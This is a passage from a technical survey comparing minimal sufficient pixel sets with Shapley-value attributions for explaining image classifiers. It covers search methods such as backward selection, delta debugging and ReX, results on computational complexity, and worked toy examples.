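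Requiring the class to stay the same for every possible value of the hidden pixels is too strict for most photographs. The hidden part of a dog picture could then contain a large cat, and the set would have to include most of the picture to rule this out. Chockler and colleagues report that this kind of requirement gives much less intuitive results for images. Allowing only small changes to the hidden pixels avoids this problem but doesn't really remove those pixels. The resulting set keeps the class the same under small changes to the other pixels, but it may not be enough to produce the class if they are missing.

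### Confidence and necessity

A model can return the right class with very little confidence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a picture that ResNet50 classifies as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of its pixels is sufficient for the same class, but with a confidence of only 0.04. Because there are many classes, 0.04 can still be the highest score.

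Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user require a fraction δ of the original confidence, which can change the minimal sufficient sets. For the three-region picture, δ = 0.9 requires a score of 0.81. Only the whole picture reaches that score, so the only minimal sufficient set is now {A, B, C}.

They also define a set as necessary if covering it with the baseline changes the class while the rest of the picture stays visible. With the original threshold of 0.5, the minimal necessary sets in the example are {A, B} and {A, C}. Hiding A alone doesn't change the class, because B and C together still score 0.6. A set that is both sufficient and necessary is a complete explanation. {A, B} and {A, C} qualify, but {A} and {B, C} do not.

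The complete explanation for the washbasin has a confidence of about 0.76, higher than the whole picture's 0.6. When the baseline covers the explanation's pixels, the network returns "toilet seat". Matching the original confidence takes 82% of the picture, including pixels that lower the score.

### Hiding one region at a time

One way to find a minimal set is to start with the whole picture and gradually hide more of it. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, do this with a backward selection method called sufficient input subsets (SIS). It needs no access to the model's internals, and they tested it on text, images and genomic data. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) summarizes SIS as removing features one after another until the confidence drops.

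In its standard form, backward selection tries hiding each remaining region and then hides the one whose loss leaves the highest score. For the three-region picture and a threshold of 0.5, this works as follows:

1. Hiding A, B or C leaves a score of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, so C goes first.
2. With A and B left, hiding A leaves 0.2 and hiding B leaves 0.6, so B goes next.
3. Hiding A would leave 0, so A stays.

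The result is {A}, the smallest sufficient set, but backward selection doesn't always find the smallest one. If B and C together scored 0.85 instead of 0.6, backward selection would hide A first and end with {B, C}.

With n regions, backward selection takes up to n(n + 1)/2 runs of the classifier. That is 1,225 runs for a 7 × 7 grid and about 1.26 billion if each pixel of a 224 × 224 image is a separate region. A faster procedure takes only n runs. It goes through the regions once in a fixed order, hiding each one and keeping it hidden if the predicted class stays the same. The result depends on the order. Trying to hide C first, then B, then A leaves {A}, while trying A first leaves {B, C}.

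Backward selection stops when hiding any single remaining region would change the class. Khadka and colleagues call the remaining set of regions 1-minimal. A 1-minimal set is truly minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of it is sufficient, if the classifier is monotonic. In a monotonic classifier, once the revealed regions give the original class, revealing more of the picture never changes it. If a 1-minimal set contained a smaller sufficient set, we could start from the smaller set and reveal all but one of the other regions in the 1-minimal set without changing the class. Hiding only that region would therefore not change the class, which contradicts 1-minimality.

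However, image classifiers are not monotonic. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a photograph that ResNet50 classifies as a ladybug when the full image is shown. A small set of its pixels is sufficient for that class, but revealing at most 20 more pixels changes the class to "eft", a young newt.

To see how this affects the search, suppose the three regions had these scores instead:

| Visible regions | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
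|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Hiding any one region of the full picture brings the score below 0.5, so backward selection stops immediately and returns the whole picture, even though A alone is enough.

### Proofs of sufficiency

Monotonicity holds for any model if sufficiency means that the predicted class stays the same for every replacement of the hidden pixels within a given range. Making another pixel visible only shrinks the set of replacements that must leave the class unchanged. Hiding one pixel at a time therefore produces a minimal set, provided that we can check sufficiency.

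Checking whether a set of pixels is sufficient requires a neural network verifier, which is software that proves that no image within a given range gets a different class. The range contains far too many images to run the classifier on each one. Bassan and colleagues describe the standard procedure for finding a minimal set. It starts with all pixels fixed at their original values and releases them one by one. If the verifier proves that the class still can't change, the pixel stays released. Otherwise, it is fixed again.

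The procedure requires one proof for every input, and verification is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. A 224 × 224 image would require more than 50,000 proofs even if the three colour values of each pixel counted as one input. This limits the method to relatively small models. The number of proofs needed to find the smallest set can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

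Bassan and colleagues found a much faster algorithm for neural additive models, which pass each input through its own small network and add up the results. Since the inputs don't interact, the algorithm can calculate separately how far each one could push the total towards another class. It ranks the inputs by this amount, then uses a binary search to find how many of the top-ranked inputs it has to keep fixed. The resulting set is provably the smallest. Ordinary image classifiers can't be handled this way because they combine pixels in ways that rule out such a ranking.

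Bassan and colleagues also point out that Anchors and SIS lack provable guarantees of sufficiency. This is a fair objection if the class has to stay the same under a range of replacements, but with one fixed baseline, a single run of the classifier is enough to prove sufficiency.

### Delta debugging

Hiding regions one at a time is slow when most of them are irrelevant. Delta debugging, a technique for reducing a program's input to the part that causes a failure, tries to discard large groups first. Khadka and colleagues adapted it to image classifiers in their method DD-CAM:

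1. Divide the units into two groups and hide each group in turn.
2. If the class survives without a group, discard that group and return to step 1 with the remaining units.
3. If the class needs every group, divide the units into twice as many groups and try again.
4. Stop when each group is a single unit and the class needs all of them.

In their example there are eight units, and the model predicts the class only if units 2 and 4 are both present. It still predicts the class without units 5 to 8, so the algorithm discards all four at once. Each half of the remaining set contains a necessary unit, so the algorithm then tests single units, discards unit 1 and then unit 3, and stops at {2, 4}. This takes 11 tests, more than the 8 that a single pass would need, but discarding whole groups helps more when there are hundreds of units and only a few are necessary. For M units, the number of tests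 grows as M log M in favourable cases and M² in the worst case.

The result is 1-minimal, with the same limitation as backward selection for classifiers that are not monotonic.

DD-CAM selects units inside the network rather than pixels. In a convolutional network, the units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are grids of activations that respond to particular patterns. In a vision transformer, they are the vectors that represent the image patches just before the final block. DD-CAM hides a unit by setting it to zero, so it doesn't have to choose a colour for missing pixels. To draw a map, it weights each selected unit by how much the class score falls without it, adds up the weighted units and enlarges the result to the size of the picture.

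The highlighted area therefore need not be a sufficient set of pixels. By the last layers, each unit can contain information from a large part of the picture. In vision transformers, DD-CAM always keeps the class token, a separate vector in which earlier blocks have gathered information from all the patches. To find out whether the highlighted pixels are sufficient, a user would have to hide the rest of the picture and run the classifier again.

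For networks whose final step adds up the contributions of the units, Khadka and colleagues test each unit only once and claim the same guarantee of 1-minimality. This guarantee can fail when some contributions are negative. Suppose three units add 1, 1 and −1.5 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 0.5. Hiding either of the first two turns the lead negative, so the algorithm keeps both. Hiding the third raises the lead to 2, so the algorithm removes it. Either of the first two would now be enough on its own, but the algorithm doesn't retest them, so it keeps both.

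### ReX

Chockler and colleagues' tool, ReX, works directly on pixels. It ranks them by their estimated responsibility for the classification and then extracts a sufficient set from the ranking.

The responsibility of a pixel or region is 1/m, where m is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it. If no such set exists, its responsibility is 0. In the three-region picture, A's responsibility is 1 because it is sufficient on its own, while B and C each have 1/2 because they are sufficient only together. Unlike Shapley values, responsibilities don't have to add up to the score.

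With the default settings, ReX proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier with every combination of them visible. This takes 14 runs, not counting the full picture and the bare baseline.
3. Calculate the responsibility of each rectangle.
4. Take the smallest combination that preserves the class, divide each of its rectangles into four and repeat steps 2 and 3. If the combination has several rectangles, refine one at a time and leave the others visible.
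5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
6. Divide the responsibility of each rectangle equally among its pixels.
7. Repeat the whole process until there are results for 20 random starting partitions, and combine the results for each pixel.
8. Start from the bare baseline and reveal the pixels in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

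The published pseudocode has a different formula for step 3. It gives a region 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions that must be hidden before hiding this one changes the class. All three regions in the example would get 1/2 under this formula. The formula also conflicts with an example in the paper, in which two rectangles that are sufficient only together get 0.5 each. If no other combination is sufficient, hiding either rectangle alone in the full picture changes the class, so k is 0 and the formula would give each of them 1.

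ReX uses many partitions because a single one can be uninformative. If the object lies where the four rectangles meet, all of them may be equally responsible, and we can't tell from that partition which pixels matter. Chockler and colleagues show how the map improves with more partitions, using a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it. One partition gives a crude map, and ten give two distinct peaks, one on each side of the person. After 100 partitions, the area around the rear tyre clearly dominates.

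The number of classifier runs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. As a rough estimate, if one rectangle is enough at each stage and every division produces equal quarters, a 224 × 224 picture needs seven divisions per partition. Twenty partitions then take about 2,000 runs, and step 8 takes one more run for each pixel it reveals.

The extracted set is always sufficient for the chosen baseline, because step 8 ends only when the classifier returns the original class. However, it may contain unnecessary pixels. If the three regions were ranked B, A, C, the extraction would reveal B, which scores 0.2, then A, which brings the score to 0.8, and return {A, B}, although A alone is enough. The last pixel revealed is always necessary within the set, because the classifier did not return the original class just before it appeared, but the extraction doesn't check whether earlier pixels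 have become unnecessary. Removing unnecessary pixels one at a time afterwards would make the set smaller, but wouldn't guarantee that it is minimal if the classifier is not monotonic.

The ranking is also approximate. ReX examines only the parts of the picture that seem responsible at a coarse scale, so it can miss important pixels that are surrounded by irrelevant ones. Chockler and colleagues say this can happen, especially in images designed to fool a classifier, but they did not encounter it in practice.

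Extraction works with any attribution map, including those from KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP, since it needs only an order in which to reveal the pixels.

### Pictures with several minimal sets

An image can have more than one minimal set, so finding one doesn't show that the classifier depends on those pixels alone. In a photograph of a starfish, Chockler and colleagues found four separate peaks of responsibility, each of which was a sufficient explanation by itself. Covering any one of these sets would leave the other three visible.

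In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for such alternatives in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They divided each image into 49 patches and counted a set of patches as sufficient if it reached 90% of the original confidence. Their beam search starts from several promising patches and adds one patch at a time to each set. After each round, it keeps only the 3 or 15 highest-scoring sets. It uses an existing attribution map to choose which patches to try first.

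For VGGNet, the search found a sufficient set of at most 10 patches, about 20% of the image area, in 80% of the images. When patches were chosen in the order given by GradCAM or I-GOS, two existing kinds of attribution map, 10 patches were enough for only about half of the images.

The evidence on how many alternative sets an image has is less clear. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two sets per image if the sets can't share patches, and about five if they can share one. But in their breakdown by image, the wider beam search found only one set in 79% of images when no overlap was allowed, and in 59% when one shared patch was allowed. These figures can't be reconciled with the averages, or with their statement that the most common numbers were two and three. Both versions show that some images have several sets, and the search may have missed others.

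In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) used the same search with superpixels and a blurred baseline, and showed three different minimal sets for one photograph of a bee-eater. They then translated the superpixels into body-part names such as head, wing and beak, to find combinations that are sufficient in many pictures of the same species. But Kelly and colleagues found no images with several explanations in their datasets of brain scans and skin lesions, so the number of minimal sets seems to depend on the kind of image.

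Shitole and colleagues designed structured attention graphs to show users the alternatives. A graph starts from up to three minimal sets that overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows the smaller sets that result from removing one patch, with the model's confidence for each. It repeats this for the smaller sets until the confidence is below 40%.

In a test of the graphs, 60 students each saw ten pictures and predicted which of two partly covered versions of each would get the higher score from the model. Students with the graphs got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS maps and 5.3 for GradCAM maps. Guessing would average 5. In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw only the minimal sets, without the smaller sets below them, did significantly worse than those with the full graphs. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing the model's scores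 for many masked pictures, which is very close to what the test asked students to predict.

### How hard are the exact answers to compute?

With one fixed baseline, a single run of the classifier shows whether a set is sufficient. Checking that the set is also minimal is much harder, because any of its many subsets might be sufficient. Chockler and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given set is a minimal sufficient set is co-NP-complete. Finding one smaller sufficient subset proves that a set is not minimal, but no known algorithm decides every case in polynomial time (time bounded by some fixed power of the number of pixels). They treat the classifier as a black box that runs in polynomial time, and they do not assume monotonicity.

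Finding the smallest sufficient set is also hard, and how hard depends on the definition of sufficiency. For neural networks with ReLU units, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that the problem is NP-complete when the other pixels are set to one fixed baseline. If the class must stay the same under every replacement within a range, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder. With random replacements it is NP^PP-hard, so it combines searching for the right set with counting the replacements that preserve the class.

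Even finding a subset-minimal set, one that contains no smaller sufficient set, can be intractable. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for a neural network or a tree ensemble when the replacements for hidden pixels come from a list of examples and the class must stay the same with a given probability, unless P = NP. One difficulty is that revealing another pixel can lower this probability, so the argument from monotonicity no longer applies.

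Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks too. For any logical formula with yes-or-no variables, one can build a network whose input has one region for each variable plus an extra region z. The score is 1 if z is visible and the other visible regions make the formula true, and 0 otherwise. Adding z therefore raises the score from 0 to 1 when the other visible regions make the formula true, and leaves it at 0 when they don't. This means the Shapley value of z is positive if some combination of regions makes the formula true, and zero if none does. Deciding whether such a combination exists is an NP-complete problem, so computing exact Shapley values is at least as hard.

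For simpler models, the two notions can differ in difficulty. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) covers sufficient sets for decision trees and for perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold:

| Model | Exact Shapley values | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum or perceptron | Easy for the sum: weight × difference from the baseline | Polynomial time |
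| Decision tree | Efficient specialised algorithm | NP-complete |
| Neural network with ReLU units | At least NP-hard | NP-complete or harder, depending on the replacements |

For a decision tree, dividing the score exactly among the inputs is easier than finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the class.

These results describe the worst case as the number of players grows. With ten regions and one baseline, the 1,024 runs that give the exact Shapley values are also enough to list every minimal sufficient set.

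## When do Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets disagree?

A Shapley value averages a region's effect over all coalitions, whereas a minimal sufficient set is a single coalition that gives the model's result. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, argued that the two are answers to different questions and can both be correct. Their examples are small rule-based models of text, where words correspond to image regions. They wrote the rules themselves, so they knew how each model reached its result. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, made the same argument for input features in general, including superpixels.

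### Two explanations of one film review

One of their models scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" gets 0.9. Only three of its words can affect the score:

| Visible words | none | very | nice | good | very, nice | very, good | nice, good | all three |
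|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.117 for "very". If a sufficient set has to reproduce the score of 0.9, the only minimal one is {very, good}. "Nice" has about three times the Shapley value of "very", but it isn't in the set.

The model reached 0.9 because the review contains "very good", and "nice" made no difference. The Shapley values also cover cases where "good" is hidden, in which "nice" keeps the score at 0.7 and "very" adds nothing. Camburu and colleagues say that minimal sets show what matters for this exact input, and Shapley values show average importance in its neighbourhood.

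With a threshold of 0.5, the minimal sets would instead be {nice} and {good}, and "very" would be in neither.

Lundberg and Lee cited people's intuitions in support of Shapley values. They asked 52 participants to divide money among three people whose team earned an amount equal to its highest individual score. The scores were 5, 4 and 0, and the most common answer was 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. The minimal sufficient set contains only the person who scored 5. However, dividing a team's earnings is the kind of problem the Shapley rule was designed for.

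The two notions often agree. For example, if a review contains only one of the model's three phrases, both explanations point to the same words. According to Camburu and colleagues, some published comparisons don't mention that the two notions don't conflict on the artificial data they used, which can give the impression that every prediction has only one correct explanation.

### Redundancy, cancellation and masking

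Shapley values don't always show whether the model needs two features together or only one of them. The same model gives 0.7 to "The movie was good, it was actually nice", with Shapley values of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". The minimal set is {nice}, so "good" is redundant. Suppose another model returned 0.1 for "nice" alone, 0 for "good" alone and 0.7 for both. The Shapley values would again be 0.4 and 0.3, although this model needs both words to reach 0.7.

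Minimal sets can omit features that cancel each other out. A second model adds up the sentiment about a beer's appearance, smell and taste, and limits the total to between −1 and 1. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", it adds 1, 0.6 and −0.6 and returns 1. The minimal set {amazing, appearance} gives the same result without smell or taste. The Shapley values include "good" (0.40) and "bad" (−0.23), but they don't show that the two cancel exactly. They also give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats all three aspects equally.

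Hiding a word can also change how the model interprets the words that remain. Another model returns only the sentiment about smell, and it assigns each sentiment word to the nearest visible aspect. "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" gets −0.3, the score for "peculiar". If "Tastes" is hidden, the nearest aspect to "horrible" is "smell", and the score drops to −1. This affects the Shapley values:

| | smell | Tastes | horrible | peculiar |
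|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −0.29 | 0.26 | −0.14 | −0.13 |

"Tastes" has twice the absolute Shapley value of "peculiar", although the model ignores taste when all the words are visible. The minimal set, {peculiar, smell}, describes the model's reasoning much better. It also stays the same when "amazing" replaces "horrible", while the Shapley value of "Tastes" falls to 0.02.

In a similar example, the minimal sets mislead and the Shapley values don't. A model that returns only the sentiment about taste reads "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." One minimal set is "Tastes" with the first "amazing", which is how the model reached its result. "Tastes" with the second "amazing" is also a minimal set, but only because hiding "smell" makes the model apply the second "amazing" to taste. A search that returned this set would give the wrong reason. The Shapley values are 0.42 for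 the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second. (The paper gives the model's score as 0.6, but its rules and the sum of the Shapley values both give 1.)

Returning several minimal sets doesn't always solve the problem. In "Tastes good, refreshing", "Tastes" and either adjective are enough together. The SIS method of Carter and colleagues returns only sets that don't overlap, so it would miss one of these two sets because both contain "Tastes".

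### The exact link for yes/no games

Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets are closely related when v has only two values. Let v(S) be 1 if the coalition S gives the original class and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that revealing more regions never destroys the class. If we reveal the regions one by one, the class appears at some point and then stays. A region's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which revealing that region makes the class appear. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure the power of voters, where a coalition has value 1 if it has enough votes to win.

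In such a game, a region has a positive Shapley value exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. The proof has two parts:

- Suppose that region i belongs to a minimal sufficient set M. Reveal the other members of M first and then i. The class appears with i, because M without i is not sufficient. No order gives i a negative credit, so its Shapley value is at least (|M| − 1)! × (n − |M|)! / n!, the fraction of orders that begin in this way.
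- Suppose that region i has a positive Shapley value. Then some coalition S is not sufficient, but becomes sufficient when i joins it. The enlarged coalition contains a minimal sufficient set. If that set did not include i, it would lie entirely within S, and S would already be sufficient.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the corresponding result for logical functions, that a feature can affect sufficiency exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient set.

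In the three-region picture with a threshold of 0.5, the minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B, C}. When the regions are added one at a time, A makes the class appear in four of the six possible orders, C in the order B, C, A, and B in the order C, B, A. The Shapley values of A, B and C are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. All three are positive because every region belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

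However, different minimal sufficient sets can produce the same Shapley values. If the minimal sufficient sets were {A, B} and {A, C}, the values would still be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, even though A would no longer be sufficient by itself.

The Shapley values match because {A, B} and {A, C} are the minimal necessary sets of the original picture. Every game of this kind has a dual, in which the sufficient and necessary sets are swapped. A region's contribution to the dual in one order equals its contribution to the original game in the reverse order, so its average over all orders is the same in both games. Shapley values therefore can't show whether a group of regions is sufficient or necessary.

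### Graded scores

Shapley values usually explain a graded score, not a yes/no result. A graded score can be split into yes/no games, one for each possible threshold. By additivity, its Shapley values are the sum of the values for these games, weighted by the width of the range of thresholds to which each game applies. For the three-region picture, this gives:

| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | A | B | C |
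|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | {A}, {B}, {C} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | {A}, {B} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | {A}, {B, C} | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | {A, B}, {A, C} | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | {A, B} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | {A, B, C} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A minimal sufficient set depends on only one row, but the Shapley values combine all the rows. If revealing regions never lowers the score, a region has a positive Shapley value exactly when it belongs to a minimal set for some range of thresholds. That range may not include the threshold that determines the class. In the film review, "nice" has a high value because it belongs to a minimal set for every threshold up to 0.7, though not for those between 0.7 and 0.9.

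### Regions that cancel

The link can also fail for yes/no games if revealing a region can destroy the class. Suppose that A alone and the whole picture both give the class, but no other set of regions does. The only minimal sufficient set is {A}, but the Shapley values are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. B and C get credit because adding either one to A destroys the class, and adding the other restores it.

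Conversely, a region can be a minimal sufficient set by itself and still have a Shapley value of zero. Suppose the model predicts the class from A, B or C alone, from B and C together, and from the whole image, but not from A and B or from A and C. Then {A} is a minimal sufficient set, but A's Shapley value is zero. A gains 1/3 from the two orders in which it comes first, loses 1/6 from the order B, A, C and another 1/6 from the order C, A, B, and contributes nothing when it comes last.

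Revealing more pixels can also make a real image classifier stop predicting the class, as in the ladybug photograph. A region with a Shapley value of zero may therefore still belong to a minimal sufficient set.

### Large extracted sets from exact Shapley values

Even when the link holds, revealing regions in the order of their Shapley values can produce a sufficient set much larger than necessary. Suppose that an image has 2n regions in n separate pairs, and that the model recognises the class whenever both regions of any pair are visible. A minimal sufficient set then has two regions. The regions are interchangeable, so by symmetry they have the same Shapley value. By efficiency the values add up to 1, so each region's value is 1/(2n).

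All regions have the same attribution, so the map doesn't show which ones belong together. In the worst case, extraction reveals one region from each of the n pairs before completing any pair, so it stops after n + 1 regions. With 50 regions, that means revealing 26 regions when 2 would be enough. Choosing at random among the tied regions takes 4ⁿ / (2n choose n) regions on average, or about 9 in this example.

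The worst case becomes certain if we change the model so that one region in each pair adds a tiny amount to the score, too little for the n additions together to reach the threshold. These n regions then have slightly higher Shapley values than their partners, so extraction reveals all of them first and always needs n + 1 regions.

Exact Shapley values can therefore also produce a large extracted set, so a large set is not evidence that KernelSHAP estimated the values badly. In this example, trying to hide each extracted region in turn would reduce the set to a single pair, only one of n equally good explanations.

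### The case against Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva consider the disagreement a flaw in how researchers use Shapley values for explanation. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They use the strict definition of sufficiency, which requires the class to stay the same for every possible value of the features outside the set. For the Shapley values, v(S) is the average output over random values of the features outside S.

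Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four binary features. The model returns 1 if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. Otherwise it returns 0. The task is to explain why it returns 0 when all four features are 0.

The only minimal sufficient set is {x₂, x₃, x₄}. If these three are 0, the output is 0 whatever x₁ is, and changing any one of them alone changes the output to 1. By the definition above, x₁ is irrelevant.

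To find the Shapley value of x₁, note that the output can be 1 only if x₁ is 0. Fixing x₁ at 0 therefore doubles the average output:

| How many of x₂, x₃ and x₄ are already fixed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output before fixing x₁ | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average output after fixing x₁ | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Contribution of x₁ | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

In a random order, x₁ is equally likely to be added at each of these four stages, so its Shapley value is the average of the last row, 11/64 or about 0.172. The other three features each get about −0.120, so x₁ has the largest absolute value even though it is irrelevant.

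Conversely, a relevant feature can wrongly get a Shapley value of zero. In an example from Huang and Marques-Silva, a model returns x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. When all three features are 1, the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three features are relevant. But x₁ has a Shapley value of zero, because fixing it raises the average output by 1/4 when only x₂ is already fixed and lowers it by 1/4 when only x₃ is.

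To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant logical functions of four features, with all 16 possible inputs for each:

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute value than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
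| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The first column counts a function if even one of its 16 inputs is bad, so it overstates how often a single explanation has the problem. The functions also include every possible truth table, most of which look random, so these shares don't measure how often the problem occurs with trained image classifiers.

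In the four-feature example, the Shapley value of x₁ is positive and the output is 0, so x₁ counts against the prediction, while the other features count in favour of it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this as a defence of Shapley values because x₁ plays no part in either producing the 0 or changing it. The sign is still informative, because setting x₁ to 0 makes an output of 1 more likely when the other features are random. Ranking features by absolute value discards this information.

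Using a fixed baseline, as is usual for images, doesn't remove the problem. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a model with two features, and one version of it has these outputs:

| x₁, x₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees the output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. Yet x₂ has the larger Shapley value, both with random replacement (0.25, compared with 0 for x₁) and with (0, 0) as the only baseline (1, compared with 0.5 for x₁).

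### Changing the value function

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes these results to the value function, not the Shapley formula, and proposes several new value functions. Marques-Silva and colleagues draw on the voting games of Shapley and Shubik for their value functions.

This approach can work because of the link for yes/no games. Let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the class whatever values the others take, and 0 otherwise. Fixing another feature can't destroy a guarantee, so the link holds, and every relevant feature gets a positive value while every irrelevant feature gets zero. In the four-feature example, x₁ gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each.

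The guarantee is essential because if v(S) were instead the proportion of random replacements that preserve the class, the Shapley values in the example would only change sign, and x₁ would still have the largest in magnitude.

However, checking guarantees takes a lot of computation. Huang and Marques-Silva had doubted in 2023 that anyone could repair the value function and still compute the Shapley values quickly. They considered a class of logical circuits for which a fast algorithm can compute the usual Shapley values, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. If the repaired values were zero exactly for the irrelevant features, computing them would also decide relevance, so a fast algorithm would imply P = NP. They proposed instead to list all minimal sufficient sets and score each feature by how often it appears in them, with more weight for smaller sets, but the number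 of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

For an image classifier with one fixed baseline, a user can give KernelSHAP a 1 for each masked image that keeps the class and a 0 for each one that doesn't. This takes no more computation than the usual method, but it guarantees the class only for that baseline. Since classifiers aren't monotonic, regions outside every minimal set can still get non-zero values.

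### Rejecting sufficiency as the standard

A defender of Shapley values can also argue that a feature can be important even if it is in no minimal sufficient set. In the beer review, "good" is in no such set, because "amazing" and "appearance" are enough for a score of 1. Yet hiding "good" while everything else stays visible lowers the score to 0.4, so the model uses a word that counts as irrelevant under the minimal-set definition.

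This case can't arise under Huang and Marques-Silva's stricter definition, because any feature that can change the class by itself is relevant under it. But their definition has limits too. In the four-feature example, changing the other features can produce a 1 only if x₁ is 0, so someone who wants to know what would make an output of 1 possible has good reason to care about x₁.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends the definition by noting that it mirrors one researchers have used since the 1990s in logic-based abduction, a field that studies how to infer explanations. It also shows that considering only the smallest sufficient sets wouldn't help, since a feature in no minimal set can't be in a smallest one. These are good reasons to consider the definition well established, but they don't prove that it captures everything people mean by importance.

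Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "no influence". Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The null-player axiom guarantees this only for a feature that doesn't change v when added to any coalition. Huang and Marques-Silva apply the phrase to features that are in no minimal sufficient set for the prediction being explained. Their examples show that Shapley values are unreliable for identifying such features, but not that the values are wrong as averages of the features' effects on v.

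### Combining the two notions

Camburu and colleagues suggest looking at both explanations together. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the minimal set shows that "nice" is enough, and the Shapley values show that "good" would also raise the score if "nice" were hidden. For the beer review, the Shapley values show that smell and taste affected the score, and the minimal set shows that the model gives the same score without them, so a reader can infer that their effects cancel out.

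In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024) summarise a 2021 result by Watson and colleagues as showing that each term in the Shapley formula measures how sufficient a feature is when added to a particular subset. The Shapley value is therefore an average of many such measurements, and it doesn't identify a sufficient set.

Bharti and colleagues instead search for one set that is both sufficient and necessary. For a set S, they measure two gaps:

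- The sufficiency gap is the distance between the original score and the average score when only S is visible.
- The necessity gap is the distance between the baseline score and the average score when everything except S is visible.

This definition of necessity is stricter than requiring a change of class, because hiding S must return the score to its baseline level. The method searches for a set of limited size that minimises α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap), where the user chooses α between 0 and 1.

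For the three-region picture, α = 1/2 and at most two regions, the best set is {A, B}:

| Set | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| {B, C} | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| {A, C} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| {A, B} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

{A} and {B, C}, the minimal sufficient sets for a threshold of 0.5, do badly because the regions outside each set still score 0.6.

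Bharti and colleagues also prove a connection with Shapley values. They treat S as one player and all the other regions as a second, and define a coalition's value as minus the distance between its score and the original score. The Shapley value of S is then at least the distance between the original and baseline scores, minus the combined gap. For {A, B}, the bound is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which equals the exact Shapley value here. They state the theorem for any α, but the bound can fail unless α is 1/2. For example, if S and the remaining regions each reproduce an original score of 1 on their own, the Shapley value of S is 1/2, but the bound for α = 1 would be 1.

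This connection applies to a two-player game, and merging regions changes the game, so S can have a high value even if its regions don't have high individual Shapley values. The search also maximises a lower bound on the value of S, so it may find a different set from the one that maximises the value itself.

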